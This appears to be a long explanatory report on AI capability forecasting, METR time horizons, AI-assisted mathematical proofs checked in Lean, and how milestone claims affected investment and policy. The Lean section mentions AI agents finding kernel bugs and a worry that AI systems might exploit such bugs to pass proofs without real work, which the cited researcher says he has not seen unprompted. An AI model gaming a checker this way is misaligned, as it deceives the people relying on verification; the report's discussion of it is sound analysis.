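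Some other forecasts were much too high. At one point, 15 forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 65.7% for the same question, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). This was 25 points too high, nearly as large an error as survey respondents had made before o3. In Epoch AI's analysis, the writer admits thinking in May 2025 that even 75% was reasonable, and blames this partly on the sudden jump from 2% to about 25%. The last Metaculus estimate, from 22 forecasters, was much closer at 42.4%.

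The survey is only a rough natural experiment. Different people answered before and after the announcement, so the survey does not show anyone changing their mind. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 scored participants from before o3 and 275 from after it, and the news may have attracted some of the later ones. The organizers recruited through social media, a newsletter and their own contacts. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance of extremely bad results from human-level AI above 10%, so they were not typical of AI researchers. The comparison also rests on one question with one outcome, and the earlier group would have looked more accurate if progress had stalled in 2025.

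The respondents overestimated some results and underestimated others. Their median forecast for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. But they expected 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks where AI reached 82%, and they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual result. For FrontierMath, 76.5% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 57.7% did.

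None of this settles whose long-term timelines are right, because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much high scores matter. Half the respondents expected a version of HLMI limited to cognitive tasks by 2030, and the AI Futures Project suggested that the respondents' good benchmark forecasts naively put AI on track for that date. But respondents who expected it later predicted benchmark scores at least as well.

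### From single results to time horizons

Many forecasters now prefer to follow one measurement across many models, because a single score depends heavily on the test and its settings, as o3's did. The most influential such measurement is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

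METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model about eight times on every task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If a model has a two-hour horizon and b is 1, it would complete 80% of half-hour tasks but only 20% of eight-hour tasks. A company that needs work done reliably should therefore pay more attention to the half-hour length, where the model succeeds 80% of the time, than to the two-hour horizon.

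The human times come from people METR hires, who have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project might finish the same work much sooner.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. The difference is greater than it sounds. Seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and 3.6 months means about 10 times:

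2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, found growth of about ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November.

The faster trend seems to have begun with reasoning models like o3. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time the first of these models appeared in 2024. People who took the o3 announcement as a sign of faster progress were right, even if they expected too much of o3 itself.

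### Why the trend is getting harder to measure

Models improved faster than METR could find tasks to test them on. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that people could do most of the original tasks in eight hours or less. Those tasks can't measure the limit of a model that completes nearly all of them. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. METR has since added much longer tasks, but these are expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one.

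The results are fragile because they rest on few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, counted just 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The post also argued that many of these were cybersecurity and machine learning problems of a kind developers deliberately train on. If so, the trend would be a poor guide to other work but still a fair guide to the tasks developers care about.

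ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number moves the trend up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are.

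For a forecaster, the steepness matters much more. Suppose that someone wants to know when the horizon will reach a working year of about 2,000 hours, starting from 27 hours in November 2026. This takes a little over six doublings:

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the date is September 2028. If today's horizon were 2.3 times shorter, the date would be only about four months later. But if the doubling time went back to seven months, the date would be the summer of 2030.

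The trend may also miss abilities that are hard to score. METR added some tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on those. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers when software can check them, as in coding and mathematics, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder. A forecaster who thinks AI research depends mainly on such choices has reason to expect later dates than the trend suggests.

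### The AI 2027 revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They have kept checking the scenario and have moved their dates both earlier and later, though critics often cite it as an example of hype.

Forecast dates at first moved later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with the results and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the events the scenario set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid 2029. By the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder, the point at which AI could replace a company's human software engineers, was late 2029. The scenario had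 placed this nearly three years earlier, although a scenario is not the same as a median forecast.

Kokotajlo's median then moved earlier again, to mid 2028, in April 2026. This was partly because METR's new data showed a faster trend, which led him to shorten his assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. The AI Futures Project gives another reason that depends more on judgment. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability from three working years to one. By July, more data had also raised the estimated pace from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's.

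The change from three years to one shows a weakness in the method. Forecasters cannot derive a date from time horizons until they decide how long a horizon is enough, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. In August the project therefore added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Its dates became only slightly earlier.

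The largest revision came three months later, mainly because of one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. He had also given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027, unless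 companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent rate of improvement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending programmers' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid 2028. When the team kept only the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Several of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. A very surprising measurement may be partly error, and fixing the figure at 1.7 ignores this possibility.

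Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to take the report on trust, as it did the FrontierMath score. But METR is independent of Anthropic and gave a wide range. It had also negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, a right Epoch AI did not have when it launched FrontierMath.

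Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many other forecasters also moved to earlier dates (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that he now expected AI to automate AI research much sooner. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. The reported speedup is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power already holds research back severely, but a shortage could still slow it later.

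### Expert panels

Broader groups of experts have been more cautious, though their latest published forecasts are older. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of experts who answer regular surveys about AI. The panel had completed three surveys by that November, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

One of its best-known results, recounted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), concerns three scenarios for 2030. The rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own, received 23%. The slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society, received 28%.

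The institute first presented these figures as the probabilities that experts gave to each scenario. Readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what happened. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report, but the 23% is easy to misquote as the chance of rapid progress.

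Another survey can already be loosely compared with events. METR (2025) reported in August that experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would become three times faster by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Fifteen months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a tripling at the top of its range. This estimate covers one company and uses a different measure, so it does not settle the question. But with more than two years left, both probabilities now look too low, and the superforecasters, who had also underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, were again further off than the experts.

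## Claims of mathematical discovery, October 2025 to December 2026

Mathematical claims ought to be easier to settle than claims about benchmark scores, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how much computing power produced it. But people who hear that AI has solved an open problem also assume that the solution is new and that it answers the question mathematicians were asking. Most disputes since October 2025 have been about these assumptions.

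### Ten Erdős problems with existing solutions

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

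Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the post embarrassing. Weil deleted it, and OpenAI staff who had repeated it apologized. The Decoder attributes the misunderstanding to the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either proving a result or finding an existing one in the literature. It adds that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who used the same phrase, knew what GPT-5 had actually done.

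The post's claim of discovery was false, but the search was useful, since solutions can go unnoticed for years in papers that use different terms. Bloom said the model's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration.

### The unit distance conjecture

Seven months later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Other arrangements do better, but Erdős conjectured that for any ε above zero, however small, the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model showed that for some fixed ε above zero, arrangements of arbitrarily many points exceed this limit.

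This time OpenAI gave outside mathematicians the proof before announcing it. Nine of them wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which contains a shorter version of the argument that they had verified themselves and traces its main ideas to earlier mathematicians, so readers could see what was new. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* contrasted the episode with Weil's post.

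Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the Fields Medalist Tim Gowers calling the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes it as the first AI proof that the field's top journal would probably have accepted from human authors. Silicon Reckoner's more critical blog post, *About that Erdős problem*, points out that OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time. Those plans are a good reason to expect heavy publicity, but they have no bearing on the proof, which nine people outside OpenAI had checked.

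### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

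Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that Alpöge's map is three-dimensional. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends several inputs to the same output, so it has no inverse. The map fit in one social media post, and other mathematicians could easily verify it. It disproves the conjecture in every dimension above two, but the original two-dimensional version is still open.

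Some mathematicians thought the result showed little about AI. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said it "did not cause me to update my priors", according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. He thought searching through a great many polynomials was exactly what machines should be good at. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of computer-checked proof, told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler. Both men were describing what AI had achieved by July, and AI passed the limit Buzzard set out 11 weeks after he described it.

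### What a Lean check establishes

Many of the later results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects plausible filler of the kind Buzzard described. If the kernel accepts a proof and has no relevant bug, the theorem, exactly as written, follows from the axioms.

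Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one people care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the proof would take one line, because any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and both parts are odd. Lean would accept this proof, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture. To catch the mistake, a mathematician has to read the definitions and the statement, but not the proof, which is often thousands of times longer.

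The kernel can also have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents had become very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers published two accounts of such flaws in August 2026. Lean now includes four additional kernels, so a false proof would have to get past several differently written programs. One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had heard people worry that AI systems would exploit kernel bugs to avoid doing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he reports that he has not seen any system try this unless asked.

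### The dispute over the Connes rigidity conjecture

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results from Astra, its next major model. One disproved a conjecture about groups that the mathematician Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can construct a larger object from any group, called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups often produce the same algebra.

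Connes conjectured that a group meeting two conditions cannot have the same algebra as a different group. The first condition, ICC, is that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. (A conjugate of an operation is the result of doing another operation, then the original, then undoing the other one.) The second, Kazhdan's property (T), is a kind of rigidity. Disproving the conjecture requires two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. OpenAI supplied an infinite family of such groups, with about 37,000 lines of Lean code that the Lean kernel accepted.

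A day later J. L. Nielsen published a paper arguing that the counterexample failed. In *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, 梦晨 (2026) describes how Nielsen traced the objects in the code back to the mathematics and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition. He argued that the steps meant to prove ICC dealt with a transformed version of the group, and that the original contained central elements. A central element commutes with everything, so its only conjugate is itself, and a group with a central element other than the identity cannot be ICC. Nielsen wrote his objections in Lean too, and that code also compiled.

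Two machine-checked arguments appeared to contradict each other. Unless Lean is inconsistent, nobody can use it to prove both a statement and its negation, so OpenAI's code and Nielsen's must have described different formal objects. Only someone who understands the groups can decide which version matches OpenAI's construction.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Nielsen directly. A spokesperson said of all ten results, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

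The conjecture is false even if Nielsen read OpenAI's code correctly, because there are two other counterexamples. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, constructed a different pair of groups with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary proof by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic hosts a third construction, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*.

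He probably did not. Zhou compares the two constructions and treats OpenAI's as valid. Both rely on the algebra keeping only part of the information about a group. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group has elements that return to the identity only after four repetitions and the other has none, so the groups are different, but the algebra does not preserve this difference. The reference site MathWorld also records the conjecture as disproved, in Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*.

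Nielsen's rejection of the result nevertheless continued to circulate. On September 13, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, shared Nielsen's abstract, which ends "The conjecture remains open." A debunking can also be an overclaim, and a forecaster who accepted this one would have wrongly reversed a justified update.

The result was still less surprising than the headlines suggested. Zhou writes that specialists already considered the original conjecture too broad and had proposed a narrower version, limited to a geometric class of groups called higher-rank lattices. The new counterexamples do not disprove that version.

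Nielsen was right that an accepted proof can fail to prove what was intended. The QbitAI article cites an audit of five common collections of Lean problems that listed 4,833 findings, all of which had passed machine checking. They included theorems with no real content and unsound axioms.

The clearest overclaim in the August release was about novelty. OpenAI said in its press release that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and later changed the wording. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognized a key argument from his 2016 paper in the result on packing high-dimensional spheres. Another proof showed that there is a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way, by combining ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had misdescribed the existing literature, as it did in October 2025, but this time the model had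 also proved something new.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions in three dimensions always remain smooth or can break down. OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026, that an internal model had proved that they can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the proof shows that the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. One such case is enough to prove that solutions can break down. The equations still work for weather forecasts and aircraft design, where engineers have long used them successfully.

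OpenAI had a Lean certificate for the proof, according to Scientific American, but had not published the proof when it described the result to reporters, so outsiders could not yet check it. The Next Web contrasts this with smaller results on related problems, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted as preprints with Lean code that anyone could run.

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a century of machine time:

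10,000 × 88 / 8,760 ≈ 100 years

The dispute that followed was over credit and doesn't affect whether the equations can break down. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, explains that Buckmaster and Alpöge had a nearly identical solution to one part of the problem, but not to the whole. They had built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

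The dispute matters for judging how independently the AI worked. If people chose the method, the proof is weaker evidence that a model can find a promising approach by itself. But Buckmaster's account also suggests that AI is progressing rapidly. He and Alpöge had advanced slowly for most of a year, then quickly from mid-August with the help of several models, and he compared the moment to Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue.

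### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on that argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, looked at the whole release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 were roughly 9% of its attempts, and the full solutions about 6%:

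372 × 0.63 / 4,000 ≈ 5.9%

In an earlier announcement, OpenAI had mentioned a success rate of 45%. The lower figure is still remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but someone who saw only the published papers would have greatly overestimated the model's reliability.

About 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported that nobody had yet done the necessary tests systematically. The risk of a mismatch varied between papers. One was a 199-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, longer than the kind of proof that Buzzard had thought in July was beyond AI. Its formal statement was nine lines long and used a standard definition, so there was little room for a mismatch.

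Mathematicians who knew the subjects were often astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that a trick from his work appeared in the solutions to two very different problems, and calls those solutions "deeply creative". Tim Santens had considered the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction".

Others objected to the release without disputing the proofs. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medalist, said that it had "annihilated" his research field and warned that it could discourage young mathematicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). A group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replies that the group does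 not represent the profession, but he also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. These complaints make most sense if the results are real, since incorrect proofs would not have had such an effect on the field.

The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement with recommendations for mathematicians, deals more directly with exaggerated claims. Collas (2026) quotes its seventh recommendation, that mathematicians "have a responsibility to support serious science journalism" and to explain AI-assisted results in public. The nine who wrote about the unit distance proof had done this in May, but explaining results is much harder when a company publishes 722 papers in a day.

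### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that for every relevant zero, a quantity called the real part is between 0 and 1. According to the hypothesis, it is always 1/2. OpenAI's October proof had ruled out values above 7/8.

The location of the zeros limits how far the number of primes below x can stray from its predicted value. The October result makes the limit roughly x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis makes it roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, leaving out smaller factors, these are:

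(10^16)^(7/8) = 10^14

(10^16)^(1/2) = 10^8

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with internal Claude models. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but by the next afternoon Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main shared library of mathematics, had certified it as correct. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), gives four reasons for certifying it, each addressing a way such a claim could fail.

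| Possible failure | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | They used the version in Mathlib, which experts in number theory and Lean had vetted |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two independent tools matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement |
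| The checker accepts a false proof | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

The first check was easy because Mathlib already contained the statement. The dispute over the Connes conjecture, by contrast, was about objects that OpenAI had defined in its own code. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not rely on an extra axiom that assumed the conclusion.

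An error shared by all the checkers is very unlikely, even though Claude also wrote one of them, con-leche. Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's own proof, and programs by other people also accepted the Riemann proof.

The certification cannot show how much of the proof came from Claude and how much from Alpöge, which forecasters would like to know. It also does not explain why the hypothesis is true, and the Lean and Mathlib communities rely on other mathematicians to explain the proof's new ideas.

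A Lean check may also cover only part of an announcement. In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They describe spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it in smooth structure, a finer property that makes calculus possible. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean verified one such counterexample, while the papers claim infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the main result has a machine-checked proof, but the claim of infinitely many depends on the written papers.

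### What a skeptic would have missed

In mid-2025, the main news about AI and mathematics was still the Olympiad gold medals. By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, dozens of which had been solved in the previous few months. Some of these solutions came from people working with heavy AI help, so the total does not measure what AI can do alone.

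Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. Most of the results were general proofs, although Blumberg had seen counterexamples as the kind of result machines should be good at.

The 2025 retraction showed that OpenAI's staff had announced something without checking it. It was very weak evidence about what AI could prove, because GPT-5 had been looking for papers, and even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Someone who concluded from it that AI could not do original mathematics would have missed nearly all of these developments. They could also have missed a genuine solution to Erdős problem 1196, which Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, proved with the help of a language model.

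It would not have taken much trust in OpenAI to avoid the mistake. Suppose that after the retraction, a skeptic gave the company's next claim only a 10% chance of being right. Suppose also that nine leading mathematicians would endorse a correct proof 90% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time. Once they had endorsed the unit distance proof, the probability should have been:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 91%

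Although these numbers are only illustrative, they show that a bad record justifies asking for better evidence but not ignoring it. The same skeptic could accept all of these proofs and still doubt that other kinds of research will speed up as much, because METR found weaker results on tasks that depend on judgment.

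## Effects on investment, policy and safety work, 2019 to 2026

Investors, governments and AI companies also react to milestone claims, but it is hard to tell how many of their decisions the claims caused. Companies usually announce a new ability when they start selling the model that has it, so people may be reacting to the product or its revenue. The timing of a decision is therefore weak evidence that a claim caused it. The best evidence is a contract or rule that ties an action to a claim, or a statement from the people who acted that the claim was their reason.

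### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft gave the term AGI a financial meaning. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

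OpenAI and Microsoft needed a way to tell when OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work but includes no test for it. In December 2024 The Information reported that under an unpublished 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could earn the maximum profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. Accountants could check this, but it is a poor measure of intelligence because competition could keep profits low for a machine that can do any job, and a narrow but lucrative product could meet the threshold.

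In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and OpenAI had agreed to have an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but did not name the experts or describe their test. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that no longer depended on AGI.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
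| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None; OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

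Under the 2025 terms, a verdict of AGI would have been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI. News outlets have reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If so, OpenAI would have saved $2 billion on every $10 billion it earned after the verdict. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, although Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, might have risen in value on the news. Giving the decision to outsiders was a sensible way to handle this conflict.

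The contract is strong evidence that both companies took a future claim of AGI seriously when they divided up money and rights. Microsoft secured access to post-AGI models before OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI. But no declaration triggered the clause, so nobody knows how the panel would have ruled or whether the companies would have accepted its decision.

### Investors and regulators

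Outside this contract, the effect of announcements on investment is hard to separate from the effect of revenue. On April 6, 2026, news came out that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. The next day Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a forum post, suggests that Anthropic may have been building excitement for an unfinished product before going public. It also objects that revenue is a poor measure of value while AI companies subsidize their customers' use. Still, the reported revenue growth alone gave investors a good reason to invest that week.

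*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) came closer to measuring a causal effect by studying the sudden release of ChatGPT. The researchers ranked companies by how much of their employees' work language models could do. In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed companies gained about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in the least exposed. The study measured share prices, not investment in AI. It also does not separate the effect of claims about ChatGPT from the effect of the working product, which anyone could try. To do that, researchers would need to compare companies with similar products and revenue that made different claims.

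Fraud cases give better evidence that false claims can attract money, because regulators can compare a company's statements with its records. In April 2025 the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the actual automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

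In an earlier SEC case involving smaller sums, the investment adviser Delphia agreed in March 2024 to pay $225,000 over its claims that it used clients' personal data in machine learning to choose investments. The SEC found that it had not done so. Delphia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Both cases were about facts a regulator could check. Prosecuting someone for saying that AGI has arrived would be much harder, because the statement can pass as an opinion about an undefined term. Enforcement therefore gives companies much more reason to avoid faking a product than to be careful about their largest claims.

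### "Sparks of AGI" and the pause letter

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that an early version of GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Bubeck later moved to OpenAI, where he was among those who wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to the Erdős problems.

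The team worried that GPT-4 had seen standard benchmarks in training, so they invented their own tasks. For example, they asked the model to draw a unicorn in a programming language for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They admitted that this approach was somewhat subjective and informal, and described the model's weaknesses in planning and arithmetic. Other researchers could not repeat the tests on the same version because OpenAI never released it.

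The title of Microsoft's 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" was an overclaim, since a collection of striking examples cannot show how reliable or general an ability is. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor. But the paper was right that GPT-4 was unusually broad for its time, and language models later became much more capable across the range of tasks it covered.

That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Sparks" and OpenAI's technical report to support a statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, Gary Marcus and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

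The citation shows that the organizers found the claim useful, but it is weak evidence that the claim caused the letter. Both documents are dated March 22. GPT-4 had come out eight days earlier, and the organizers called for a pause on training more powerful systems, so the model itself was probably the main trigger. Concern about advanced AI was also much older than either document.

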